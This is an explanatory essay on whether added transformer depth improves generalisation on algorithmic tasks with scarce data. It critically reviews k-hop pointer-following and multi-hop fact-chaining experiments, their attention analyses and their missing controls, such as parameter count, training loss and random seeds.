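# Does extra depth help transformers generalise on algorithmic tasks when training data is limited?

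## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes a sequence of symbols through a stack of layers. The number of layers is the network's depth. Some experiments have found that extra layers help when there are few training examples. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) trained transformers to follow chains of pointers and reported that, with only 1,000 training sequences, deeper networks did better on new sequences, at least for short chains. One would expect extra layers to do harm with so few examples, because each layer adds parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which give the network more room to memorise the examples instead of finding the rule behind them. The six-layer network had about 1.2 million parameters, and the two-layer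 network had about 413,000.

Such a result has several possible explanations, and some of them have little to do with memorising.

### Layers, depth and width

A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each symbol, or token, in its input. The length of that vector is the network's width. Each layer updates all the vectors, first with attention and then with a feed-forward step.

Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its vector, and the match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the other's value it receives. If the rows of X are the vectors, a single attention "head" computes

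$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q(X)K(X)^{\top}\big)\,V(X),$$

where softmax turns each row of match scores into positive weights that add up to one. A layer runs several heads side by side and adds their output to the vectors it received. The feed-forward part then applies the same small network to every position separately, so that no information crosses between positions. Roughly, attention fetches and the feed-forward part transforms what attention has fetched.

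Within a layer, all positions are computed in parallel, but each layer needs the previous layer's output, so layers act as sequential steps. If a network must look something up to find out where to look next, the second look-up naturally goes in a later layer. The number of layers need not match the number of steps, since a layer can also join partial chains that different positions have already computed.

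Depth and width both cost parameters. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, use the formula

$$2\,d_{\text{model}}\,d_{\text{ff}} + 4\,d_{\text{model}}\,d_{\text{attn}}$$

for one layer, where d_model is the width, d_ff the inner size of the feed-forward part and d_attn the size of the attention vectors. At width 128, with attention vectors of the same size and the customary feed-forward size of four times the width, this gives 196,608 parameters. The networks of Sanford and colleagues grew by 198,272 with each layer, and the small difference consists of terms that the formula leaves out. Adding layers raises the total in proportion. Doubling every dimension inside a layer multiplies that layer's count by four.

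### Tasks, training data and tests

The experiments use algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, multiplication and following pointers, where a known exact procedure computes the correct answer from the input. The experimenter can produce as many examples as needed, and every answer is either right or wrong.

Training can then follow one of two regimes. In fresh-sample training, also called the infinite-sample regime, the experimenter draws new examples at every step. Sanford and colleagues drew 32 new sequences at each of 100,000 steps, 3.2 million in all, so the network had no fixed set to memorise. In the finite-sample regime, the experimenter draws a fixed set once and reuses it. With 1,000 sequences and the same schedule, each sequence is used about 3,200 times. The network can then overfit, meaning it fits the training examples but does badly on new ones.

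Training accuracy alone does not show whether a network has memorised its training examples. Lee and No (2026) built a probe for memorisation in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*. Their transformers learned to fill in a table of scores for aligning two short strings, where each inner entry follows from three of its neighbours. To every correct table they attached four random bits, fixed for that example. No rule predicts those bits, so a network can only memorise them. On small training sets, accuracy on the tables and on the random bits rose on similar timescales, while accuracy on new examples stayed low. On larger sets, the networks fitted the long, rule-governed tables before the four random bits. Lee and No treat the probe as a diagnostic and do not claim that it sorts training examples exactly into learned and memorised ones.

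New inputs can be drawn in the same way as the training inputs (in-distribution) or differ from them systematically (out-of-distribution). For algorithmic tasks, the usual out-of-distribution test is length generalisation, which *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) defines as generalising to sequences longer than any seen in training. Success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on the other. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) found, averaging over ten runs, that models produced nearly perfect output on inputs like their training data but did very badly on inputs with a different structure. Extra depth does not necessarily close that gap. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers often did better in-distribution than a 4-layer one but still failed on samples more complex than those in training.

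Some researchers use a test that falls between these two. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) train a network on small instances of a task, then allow it a few extra examples as the instances grow. The number of extra examples rises only with the logarithm of the instance size. They allow these because attention spreads more thinly over longer inputs, so even a correctly learned procedure may need some readjustment. The question about depth and small training sets starts from in-distribution tests, and results from those tests should not be taken as evidence of extrapolation.

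### Two rules that fit the same examples

In an invented example task, the input is a list of four numbers, each from 1 to 4. The correct procedure is to read the first number, go to that position in the list, and report the number there. A simpler rule is to report the last number in the list.

| List | Follow the pointer | Copy the last number |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1, 3 | 3 | 3 |
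| 3, 4, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 (new) | 4 | 1 |

If the first four lists are the whole training set, both rules have a perfect training score, and only the new list separates them. The new list is an in-distribution test because it is the same kind as the training lists. A list of eight numbers would be an out-of-distribution test.

The two rules agree on 112 of the 256 possible lists. If four lists are drawn at random, the chance that all of them fall among those 112 is about 3.7 per cent, and for ten lists it is about 1 in 3,900. More data therefore quickly rules out this shortcut, but it doesn't rule out plain memorisation, which fits any training set and leaves the answers to all other lists open. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with one of the rules that fit the data rather than another.

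### Three ways in which depth can help

Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, divide the theory of deep learning into questions of expressiveness, optimisation and generalisation. The possible benefits of depth fall into the same three categories.

A network's expressivity is the range of functions that a network of its size can compute with some setting of its weights. A narrow one-layer network may be unable to follow a pointer through a long list with any setting, while a two-layer network of the same width can. The deeper network would then perform better even with unlimited training data, so its advantage is not evidence about overfitting.

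Optimisation concerns whether training finds a good setting of the weights when one exists. Both networks might be able to follow the pointer, but the shallow one might still fail to learn how, or need ten times as many training steps. Linear networks, for example, are stacks of matrices with nothing in between, so a stack of any depth is equivalent to a single matrix and depth adds no expressivity. Yet *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) showed that adding layers to such a network can speed up training, even on simple regression problems. Cohen and Razin explain that when the starting weights are small, stacking the matrices promotes movement in directions that training has already taken, somewhat like momentum.

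The remaining case is inductive bias. Both networks can compute the correct rule and both fit the training set, but the deeper one more often learns the rule that also holds for new inputs. Only this case fully answers the question, because limited data can be fitted by several rules and depth helps the network learn the correct one. Such an effect is at least possible in principle. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that, in simpler networks without attention, three layers can learn some functions from far fewer examples than two layers of unlimited width when the learner favours small weights.

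The three cases are easier to define than to separate. On expressivity and optimisation, *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) conjectures that if shallow networks of reasonable size cannot approximate a rich class of functions, no "statistical query" algorithm can learn that class, even one that outputs a deeper network. These algorithms are a broad family that learns from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. If the conjecture is right, a proof that depth makes a function representable would be weak evidence that training will find it.

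Optimisation and inductive bias are even harder to separate. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) argues that what people call a bias towards better solutions may largely be faster learning on the true distribution. It compares a convolutional image classifier with a fully connected one that can represent everything the convolutional one can. Both came close to zero error on 50,000 training images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned much faster when both networks were trained on fresh images at every step, and each network's test performance was nearly the same as when it was trained on the fixed set of 50,000.

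It is unclear how far this carries over to algorithmic tasks. The experiments used images, and the two regimes differed more at small sample sizes, which are the sizes at issue in the question about depth. Still, researchers who find that deeper transformers generalise better from 1,000 sequences should report how fast each depth learns from fresh sequences.

### What an experiment has to control

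To show that depth supplies an inductive bias, an experiment has to account for whether models of both depths can represent a solution, how many parameters they have, how much computation they use, how well they fit the training data, and how much results vary randomly between runs.

A test should first establish that the shallow network can represent the task, since otherwise the comparison is about expressivity. A proof or an explicit construction can settle this. So can successful training on unlimited fresh examples, which shows that suitable weights exist and that training can find them. If training fails, the result is inconclusive, as suitable weights may exist that training did not find. Width complicates the comparison, because in the idealised model used by Sanford and colleagues, a sufficiently wide transformer can gather the whole input at one position and leave the rest to the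 feed-forward part, which makes extra layers unnecessary. Davidovich and Ringel make use of width by analysing infinitely wide transformers, which can approximate any function, so any remaining limits come from inductive bias. However, their analysis deliberately sets aside the possible benefits of depth.

Changing the depth of an ordinary transformer always changes something else. If the width is fixed, the parameter count rises with depth, and keeping the parameter count fixed requires shrinking some part of each layer. Petty and colleagues shrank the feed-forward part and left the attention mechanism unchanged. An experiment that compares depths both ways is more useful than one that uses either alone, but many published designs do neither, often for good reasons. For example, So and colleagues, who were studying the size of the training set, gave a network of D layers a width of 64D and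 D attention heads. By the formula above, going from four layers to six more than triples the parameters in the layers, so a difference between the two networks could not be attributed to depth.

If a deeper network also has more parameters, its better performance may not be due to depth. Larger language models tend to perform better for reasons unrelated to their shape, and a comparison that lets size vary cannot rule out a similar effect here. This is true even though the risk of overfitting would make a win by the larger network more impressive.

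Networks trained for the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation. At a fixed parameter count, deeper networks need somewhat more arithmetic operations per step, and Petty and colleagues found that training time per step grew roughly linearly with the number of layers. A fair comparison should therefore state whether the networks were given the same number of steps, operations or hours.

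The control most specific to inductive bias is to compare networks at the same training loss. If the shallow network has reached 90 per cent accuracy on its training set and the deep one 100 per cent, the difference on new inputs may only reflect unfinished training. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their networks until training error fell to 1 per cent. Petty and colleagues compared theirs at equal in-distribution loss. This suited their question about out-of-distribution accuracy, but it would not suit one about in-distribution accuracy, because it would equalise nearly the same quantity that the experiment is meant to measure.

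Finally, the random seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the examples, and on algorithmic tasks it can determine the result. When Davidovich and Ringel tested how well transformers generalised string matching to longer inputs, the average over runs suggested success, but individual runs often behaved differently. A single deep network beating a single shallow one is therefore weak evidence that depth helps. Even careful studies sometimes use too few runs. Petty and colleagues averaged their main results over five runs, but used only one run per condition for their comparisons at equal loss.

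## Following pointers with 1,000 training sequences

Sanford and colleagues based their experiment on the induction heads task, named after an attention pattern observed in trained language models. A network reads a string of letters, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last letter, and outputs the letter that came after it. The k-hop task repeats this step k times, each time starting from the letter that the previous step reached.

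Their example string is "baebcabebdea":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

The string ends in a. The most recent earlier a is at position 6, and b follows it at position 7, so one hop gives b. The second hop starts from position 7. The most recent b before that is at position 4, and c follows it at position 5, so two hops give c. The b at position 9 doesn't count, because the search only runs backwards from the current position. A third hop has no answer, since no c appears before position 5.

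If X_i is the letter at position i, a single hop leads to

$$\mathrm{find}^1(i)=\max\{\,j\le i : X_{j-1}=X_i\,\},$$

or to 0 if no such j exists. Longer chains apply the same function repeatedly:

$$\mathrm{find}^k(i)=\mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\big).$$

For every position i in the string, the network has to output the letter at find^k(i).

### Pointer doubling

The obvious procedure takes one hop per layer after the first. In layer 1, each position copies the letter before it. In layer 2, each position attends to the most recent position whose preceding letter matches its own letter, which completes one hop. Each further layer adds a hop, so k hops take k + 1 layers.

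Pointer doubling is faster because, from layer 3 onwards, each layer combines pointers from the previous layer and so doubles the number of hops they cover. After layer 2 in the example, position 12 holds a pointer to position 7, and position 7 holds a pointer to position 5. In layer 3, position 12 reads the pointer stored at position 7, which gives it a two-hop pointer to position 5. All positions do this at the same time. In layer 4, each position reads the two-hop pointer stored where its own pointer leads, which gives it a four-hop pointer. Six layers reach 16 hops this way, whereas the one-hop-per-layer procedure needs 17.

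Sanford and colleagues' theorem states that $\lfloor \log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for k hops, with one attention head per layer and a width that does not grow with the length of the string. For k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, this follows from doubling. For numbers in between, the formula rounds down, and the proof printed in February 2024 does not quite establish this. The proof builds k from its binary digits, so three hops should combine a two-hop pointer with a one-hop pointer. However, the printed step at layer 3 combines two one-hop pointers, which makes only two hops, and the third hop takes another layer. The doubling procedure therefore needs $\lceil \log_2 k\rceil + 2$ layers, or four for three hops, although another construction may need only the three stated in the theorem. This difference does not affect a comparison between four layers and six.

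A transformer of moderate size needs two layers to follow even one hop. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be to do this task.

There is also a lower bound on depth for long chains, which depends on a conjecture about parallel computing. Suppose many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds to find out whether N nodes form one ring or two rings of half the size. The conjecture is that the number of rounds they need grows at least in proportion to log N. Sanford and colleagues proved that such machines can simulate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, and that a k-hop string can encode the ring problem. If the conjecture is true, the depth needed for k hops grows at least in proportion to log k, as long as the width times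 the number of heads stays well below k. This bound describes only how depth grows with k, so it gives no minimum depth for three hops. The trained networks also don't meet the width condition, since their width was 128 and their largest k was 16.

### The networks and their data

The networks followed the design of GPT-2, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. They had two to six layers, a width of 128 and four attention heads per layer. Each input consisted of 100 tokens: a number k from 0 to 16, followed by 99 letters from an alphabet of four. The letters were random except that neighbouring letters always differed. The value of k specified the task, so a single network had to learn 17 tasks. The simplest, k = 0, was to copy the string.

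Because Sanford and colleagues drew k at random for each sequence, a training set of 1,000 sequences contains only about 59 for each task. Each sequence supplies an answer at up to 99 positions, which gives at most about 5,800 answers for three hops. A set of 3,000 sequences contains about 176 per task. There are about 2 × 10^47 possible strings, so a test string will almost never have appeared in training.

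All networks had the same training schedule and learning rate. The experimenters tested them on 100 new sequences per task and measured the share of positions with a wrong answer. They left out positions where the chain runs off the start of the string. Long chains often do, so a network could otherwise score well at 16 hops by mostly reporting that there is no answer.

### The depth threshold with fresh sequences

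When every step used new sequences, each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops that a network could follow.

| Layers | Parameters | Longest chain followed with small error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413,440 | 1 hop |
| 3 | 611,712 | 2 hops |
| 4 | 809,984 | 4 hops |
| 5 | 1,008,256 | 8 hops |
| 6 | 1,206,528 | 16 hops (the longest tested) |

The two-layer network got at least 10 per cent of positions wrong on every chain longer than one hop. The three-layer network's error stayed within 1 per cent for one and two hops, then rose quickly on longer chains. These limits fit pointer doubling well.

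Networks below the threshold still did better than chance. On 16 hops, the four-layer network got 61 per cent of positions wrong, while a uniform guess among four letters would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. Sanford and colleagues suggest that width made up for some of the missing layers, because the networks were wider than their input was long. The small alphabet also helps. With four letters and no immediate repeats, a hop moves back three positions on average, so the answer to a three-hop question is typically about nine positions away.

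To find out how the successful networks worked, the experimenters compared each attention head with the look-ups in their construction. On their scale from 0 to 1, a head scores 1 for a j-hop look-up if it puts all its attention on exactly the positions that j hops lead to. In the six-layer network, on one 16-hop test string, they picked out a head in layer 1 that attended to the preceding letter and heads in layers 2 to 6 that attended one, one, two, three and eight hops back. Pointer doubling would give one, one, two, four and eight. Scores averaged over ten strings also showed the look-ups getting longer from layer to layer.

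### Training on 3,000 and on 1,000 sequences

Networks of every depth did nearly as well when trained on a fixed set of 3,000 sequences as when trained on unlimited fresh ones. Somewhat surprisingly, the six-layer network did not overfit badly, even though it had about 400 parameters for every training sequence and saw each sequence more than 1,000 times. Sanford and colleagues take this as support for the idea that, if a small transformer can fit the data perfectly, larger ones will in practice find the same solution.

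With 1,000 training sequences, most networks did badly on most tasks, and all failed on long chains. Depth made a difference on short chains. The four-layer network did relatively well at two hops but poorly at three, where the six-layer network had a far lower error.

Sanford and colleagues then scored the attention heads of these two networks on ten three-hop strings. For each layer, the table gives the highest score any head reached for the one-hop look-up.

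| Layer | Four-layer network | Six-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 5 | – | 0.93 |
| 6 | – | 0.92 |

In these strings, one hop leads to the preceding position a third of the time, so a head that always attends to the preceding letter scores about 0.33. Values near 0.33 are therefore not signs of a half-learned look-up. Clean look-ups begin at layer 3 in the four-layer network and at layer 4 in the six-layer network.

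Three layers of one-hop attention are enough to follow three hops, even though each position attends to the same place in all three. In layer 4, each position copies the letter one hop away. By layer 5, the place it attends to holds the letter one hop further on, so the position gets the letter two hops away. In layer 6, the same step gives it the letter three hops away. The four-layer network has only two such layers, so this mechanism would take it two hops but not three, which is consistent with its results.

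According to Sanford and colleagues, neither network learned pointer doubling, although a head in the last layer of each partly matches a two-hop look-up (0.55 in the six-layer network, 0.40 in the four-layer one). Whether they learned doubling hardly matters for three hops, because doubling and going one hop at a time both take three layers of look-ups after the layer that copies the preceding letter. Doubling would only start to save layers at four hops.

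These scores show where the heads attend, but they do not prove that the networks' answers depend on those heads. A stronger test would be to disable the heads and check whether three-hop accuracy falls sharply.

### Why the deeper network did better

Expressivity alone doesn't explain the gap. Four layers are enough for three hops with either procedure, and the four-layer network learned chains of up to four hops when it was trained on fresh sequences. Its width and number of training steps were the same in both cases.

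Sanford and colleagues propose that extra depth allows the network to use a simple circuit. With little data, the six-layer network learned a plain step-by-step construction that the four-layer network did not. They suggest that depth's suitability for composing steps "may thus provide a favorable inductive bias". They mostly hedge this explanation, using "possibly" and "suggests".

The attention scores allow a more specific version of the idea. In the networks trained on fresh sequences, heads with strong one-hop scores appear as early as layer 2 (0.93 in the four-layer network and 0.92 in the six-layer one). With 1,000 sequences, they first appear later in both networks. A four-layer network can only follow three hops if its first look-up is in layer 2, so a delay of one layer leaves it unable to follow all three. The six-layer network started two layers later, in layer 4, which still left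 enough layers for three hops.

Extra layers give the step-by-step procedure more ways to fit into the network. The procedure has four operations in a fixed order, one that copies the preceding letter and then three lookups. If each operation takes its own layer, there is one way to fit them into four layers, five ways to fit them into five, and 15 ways to fit them into six. If training with little data places the operations somewhat haphazardly, a deeper network has a better chance of ending up with the complete sequence. This rough count does not measure how likely training is to reach each arrangement.

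On this reading, the result has less to do with a tendency to learn compositional rules than the phrase "inductive bias" might suggest, because the four-layer network also chained look-ups but had too few layers to finish. The effect could still be called an inductive bias if both networks fitted the training set, but it would depend on the number of steps in the task and would probably fade for tasks that need only one or two. This reading also does not explain why scarce data delays the first look-up.

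Longer chains could test this idea. A six-layer network that starts its look-ups at layer 4 and follows one hop per layer should fail at four hops, while one that doubles the number of hops with each layer would reach four in the same three layers. If the advantage instead came from a general preference for simple functions, it should matter less where the look-ups start.

### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

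The six-layer network had 49 per cent more parameters than the four-layer one, because Sanford and colleagues kept the width fixed. They also trained networks with eight heads and twice the width, at 256. Doubling the width helped about as much as adding one layer, but it added far more parameters. A wide four-layer network had 3.19 million parameters and performed roughly like a narrow five-layer network with 1.01 million. The wide two-layer network had more parameters than the narrow six-layer one but could follow only much shorter chains, so parameter count did not set the depth threshold.

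But the experimenters trained the wide networks only on fresh sequences, not on the same 1,000 sequences. If a wide four-layer network trained on those 1,000 also failed at three hops, a shortage of parameters could not be the reason, and the case for depth would be much stronger. If it succeeded, size or width would be a plausible alternative to depth as the explanation.

Sanford and colleagues attribute the poor results with 1,000 sequences to overfitting, but their small-data plots show only errors on new sequences, not training error. The four-layer network's failure may therefore partly reflect unfinished training. They also don't compare how quickly the two depths learn three hops from fresh sequences, so the deeper network's advantage might simply come from faster learning, as Nakkiran and colleagues argued for image classifiers.

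The experiments also use only two training set sizes, and the results change drastically between them. Near the size at which networks start to succeed, a small difference in how many sequences each network needs can produce a large difference in error. In an invented example, six layers need 900 sequences to learn three hops and four layers need 1,200. At 1,000 sequences the gap in error would look dramatic, although the deeper network needs only a quarter less data. Runs at 500, 1,500 and 2,000 sequences would show whether depth changes the number of sequences needed by a little or a lot.

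The most serious weakness is probably the small number of runs. The list of trained networks has 20 entries: ten trained on fresh sequences, five on 3,000 sequences and five on 1,000. Each combination of depth, width and training set appears only once. The version published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning does not add repeated seeds or error bars to the small-data results. The 100 test sequences per task measure each trained network's error fairly precisely, but not how much that error would change with other starting weights or another draw of 1,000 training sequences. The delayed look-ups also come from only one network of each depth.

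A single network of each depth produced the results for all 17 tasks, so the tasks don't count as 17 separate experiments. The analysis of attention with small data covers only three hops. Sanford and colleagues nevertheless make the general empirical claim that if a transformer overfits on some k, adding layers while holding k fixed improves its performance. Five networks trained on 1,000 sequences are too few to support a claim that broad, and their own results limit it, because every depth did badly on long chains.

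### Later work on the same task

The closest experiment to a replication is part of a study with a different aim. In *Positional Attention*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) compared standard transformers with a variant whose attention depends only on positions, not on the content of the input. They used the k-hop task as a hard case for the variant because the letters determine where to look. They limited the chains to three hops and the strings to a length of 30, and reported the median and the 10th-to-90th percentile range over ten runs.

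One experiment varied the number of training samples with the depth fixed at eight layers, and another varied the depth with the number of samples fixed at 50,000. At 50,000 samples, standard transformers with as few as three layers had near-zero loss on new in-distribution sequences. This gives some support to the theorem's count of three layers for three hops, at least for short strings, whatever procedure those networks used. It also makes limited expressivity a less likely explanation for the earlier four-layer failure.

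Back de Luca and colleagues varied depth and training set size separately, so neither series shows what depth does when data are scarce. Testing that would require several depths at each of several small training set sizes. At 50,000 samples, a standard transformer with three layers already does almost perfectly, so extra layers can improve it only a little. The position-only variant did benefit from more layers, but the researchers attribute this to expressivity, as the variant needs more layers to carry out the same computation. Both kinds of network did poorly on test strings with letters that were absent from training, so even near-zero loss did not mean they had learned a procedure that works for any alphabet.

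The same study contains a theoretical result that points the other way. For position-only transformers, Back de Luca and colleagues proved an upper bound on the difference between training error and expected error on new inputs. Leaving out minor terms, it has the form

$$C^{\,cL}\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{m}},$$

where L is the number of layers, m the number of training examples, c a constant, and C depends on the number of heads and the size of the weights. When C is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth, and standard attention adds another factor of that kind. If the bound were a good guide, deeper networks would need more data. It is a worst-case guarantee, however, and the actual difference can be far smaller, so it doesn't contradict the three-hop result. It does mean that this line of theory offers no support for the idea that depth reduces the need for data.

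Other papers have used the k-hop task for different purposes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, designed a form of attention that needs less computation, proved that it can solve the task with nearly optimal depth, and reported that networks using it can be trained to solve the task approximately. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a five-layer network without feed-forward parts that learned a two-hop version with a vocabulary of 48 tokens. It studies which circuits emerge during training, and results from a single depth can't show what additional layers contribute.

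No one appears to have published a repeat of the 1,000-sequence comparison itself. Sanford and colleagues trained all 20 of their networks on one 2021 laptop, so a small research group should be able to repeat it with ten seeds for each depth, a few more training set sizes and the missing wide networks.

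## Chaining stored facts in one forward pass

In the pointer task, the input string contains all the links of the chain, and each layer can read them again. When a language model answers a question about the world, it often has to retrieve the links from its weights instead.

Suppose a network has learned two invented facts: Mira's teacher is Oskar, and Oskar's landlord is Petra. If asked who the landlord of Mira's teacher is, the network has to identify Oskar, whom the question never mentions, before it can look up his landlord, Petra. Researchers call Oskar the bridge entity, and a question that needs k stored facts a k-hop question. The network has to answer in a single forward pass, meaning one run through its layers without writing down any intermediate steps.

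The look-ups have to happen in order, so it matters where the network stores each fact. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer. If only the lower layers store the fact about Oskar's landlord, the network can answer a direct question about Oskar but may fail on the question about Mira, because those layers have already run by the time it has identified Oskar. It needs another copy of the fact in a higher layer.

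### The data needed for two, three and four hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on questions of this kind. Their larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "employer", and the smaller has 250 people and 10 relations. They divided the people into five equal groups. Each relation links a person in one group to a randomly chosen person in the next, and every question starts with a person in the first group.

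The training data always included all the single facts and a sample of k-hop questions with their answers. The test used k-hop questions left out of that sample, so the training data covered every fact needed to answer them, but not the particular combination.

The main network had 12 layers and a width of 768. For two hops, the researchers trained it on 4,000 questions from the smaller dataset or 20,000 from the larger one. For longer chains, they increased the number of training questions in steps and counted a task as learned once test accuracy passed 80 per cent. Guessing would give 2 per cent accuracy on the smaller dataset and 1 per cent on the larger one. The accuracies below are averages over three runs.

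| Dataset | Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | – | 4,000 (99.8%) |
| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 8,000 (12.6%) | 20,000 (99.9%) |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 40,000 (9.2%) | 80,000 (96.4%) |
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | – | 20,000 (99.9%) |
| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 (4.9%) | 200,000 (94.6%) |
| Larger | 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 (6.3%) | 2,000,000 (100%) |

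Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by four or five on the smaller dataset and by ten on the larger one. Yao and colleagues describe this as exponential growth, but three chain lengths are few for such a claim. The two-hop requirement may also be lower than the table suggests, because they tried no smaller training sets. The number of possible questions grows even faster, so the share the network had to see fell with each hop, from 50 per cent to 25 and then 12.5 on the larger dataset.

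To find the cause, the researchers limited the first two relations in the four-hop questions to one choice each. The network then needed only 20,000 questions, down from two million. This restriction leaves 400 combinations of relations, as many as in the ordinary two-hop task. The researchers conclude that the number of combinations, not the number of facts in the chain, determines how much data the network needs. However, a network can learn two fixed relations as a single mapping from the 100 starting people, so the restricted questions may not need four separate look-ups.

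### Starting with easier questions

Curriculum learning considerably reduced the number of training questions needed. The network trained first on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions together, and finally on all three lengths, for the same total number of training steps as before. On the larger dataset, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on four-hop questions after training on 100,000 of them, a twentieth of the original number. It also trained on 132,000 shorter questions, so the total number of questions fell about ninefold.

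Even with the curriculum, longer chains needed more training questions. Training on 40,000 three-hop questions gave 96.3 per cent accuracy on three hops, but training on the same number of four-hop questions gave only 36.1 per cent on four.

The order of the questions made a large difference. When Yao and colleagues mixed the shorter questions in from the start, the four-hop requirement halved on the smaller dataset but stayed at two million on the larger one. They measured during training which layers the answers depended on, and found that the curriculum network added each look-up on top of the ones it already had. The network trained only on four-hop questions developed its first three look-ups at about the same time, around step 17,000 of 40,000.

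*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) provides a theoretical counterpart to these results. Its task alternates between k reorderings of N items given in the input and k reorderings that the network must store. The paper proves that any statistical query algorithm trained only on full-length chains needs either examples or computation that grow exponentially with k. If the training data also includes chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially. The proof holds whether the shorter chains come first or all lengths are mixed together, but mixing helped much less in the four-hop experiment on the larger dataset.

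### The number of layers

Yao and colleagues also trained networks with two to five layers on the smaller dataset. For each chain length, they used the number of questions that had been enough for a 12-layer network and left all other settings unchanged.

| Hops | Training questions | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
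| 4 | 80,000 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Longer chains needed more layers. But each layer at this width adds about 7.1 million parameters, so the five-layer network had two and a half times as many parameters in its layers as the two-layer one. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and did not test a shallow, wider network for comparison.

The two-layer network may have done better on four hops than on three partly because it had four times as many questions to learn from. Shortcuts may also have helped. The relations are random, so several people can share the same teacher. After a few steps, many starting points lead to the same few people, so the last relations in the question narrow down the answer. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* reports a strong version of this problem on an early dataset, where networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80, but their answers depended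 mostly on the last few relations. The researchers then switched to relations that never lead two people to the same person.

A test on a trained 12-layer network supports the idea that the network does one look-up after another. For four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the last token's vector, in one layer at a time, with the vector from a question that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person affected the answer most in layer 1, changing the second did so mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later people followed in higher layers. Unlike the attention scores in the 1,000-sequence experiment, this test shows that the answers depended on the intermediate results.

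The researchers also proved a lower bound on depth. In each question, the relations come first and the starting person last, as in "Who is the landlord of the teacher of Mira? Answer:". Tokens in these networks cannot attend to later tokens, so nothing computed at the relation words can depend on Mira. The network can combine the relations with the starting person only at the last four tokens, from her name onwards.

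The proof assumes that where each head attends does not depend on the starting person. Each head then gives each of the four tokens a summary of the relation words that is the same for every starting person. In a network with L layers, H heads per layer, width d and p bits per number, these summaries hold at most 4LHdp bits. They have to specify the whole chain of relations, because the answer must be right for anyone the question might name. Yao and colleagues constructed two relations that can form at least (3/2)^k different mappings in chains of length k. Specifying one of these mappings takes more than k/2 bits, so

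$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}.$$

If width, precision and number of heads stay fixed, the required depth therefore grows linearly with k for this pair of relations, but the constant is tiny. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the bound requires less than one layer for chains of up to a million hops, so it cannot explain why three-layer models did badly on four-hop chains.

The proof also assumes that attention does not depend on the starting person. The researchers consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way in which such dependence would help, but they leave open whether the proof can do without the assumption. Even without it, a standard conjecture about circuits implies that the number of layers must grow with k for some sets of relations, though it does not give the rate.

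### Why depth can be logarithmic when the facts are in the input

Pointer doubling keeps the depth logarithmic for the k-hop strings of Sanford and colleagues because each letter has its own position in the input, and the network can build a partial chain at each position.

The question about Mira has no token position for Oskar, so the network cannot look up his landlord until a layer has identified him. The natural procedure is therefore to do the look-ups in sequence, with each further hop taking at least one more layer.

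A network could still double its steps by combining relations before it knows the starting person. It would have to turn "teacher" and "landlord" into "landlord of the teacher" for everyone at once. For 500 people, a table of the answers takes about 4,500 bits. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers could in principle hold that, but the table grows with the number of people, and merging two such tables in one layer is much harder than looking up one person. Yao and colleagues found no sign of relations being combined this way in their trained network, where nearly all the information about the intermediate people was at the last token.

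Storing facts in the weights does not by itself rule out logarithmic depth. Wang and colleagues constructed a transformer that solves their task with log₂ k + 1 layers when k is a power of two, even though half of the reorderings are in the weights. Their input has a separate token for every item at every step of the chain, or kN tokens in all. Each token starts a partial chain from its own item, and the layers join these chains together. Logarithmic depth therefore depends on whether the input has positions where the network can work on later parts of the chain before it has finished the earlier ones.

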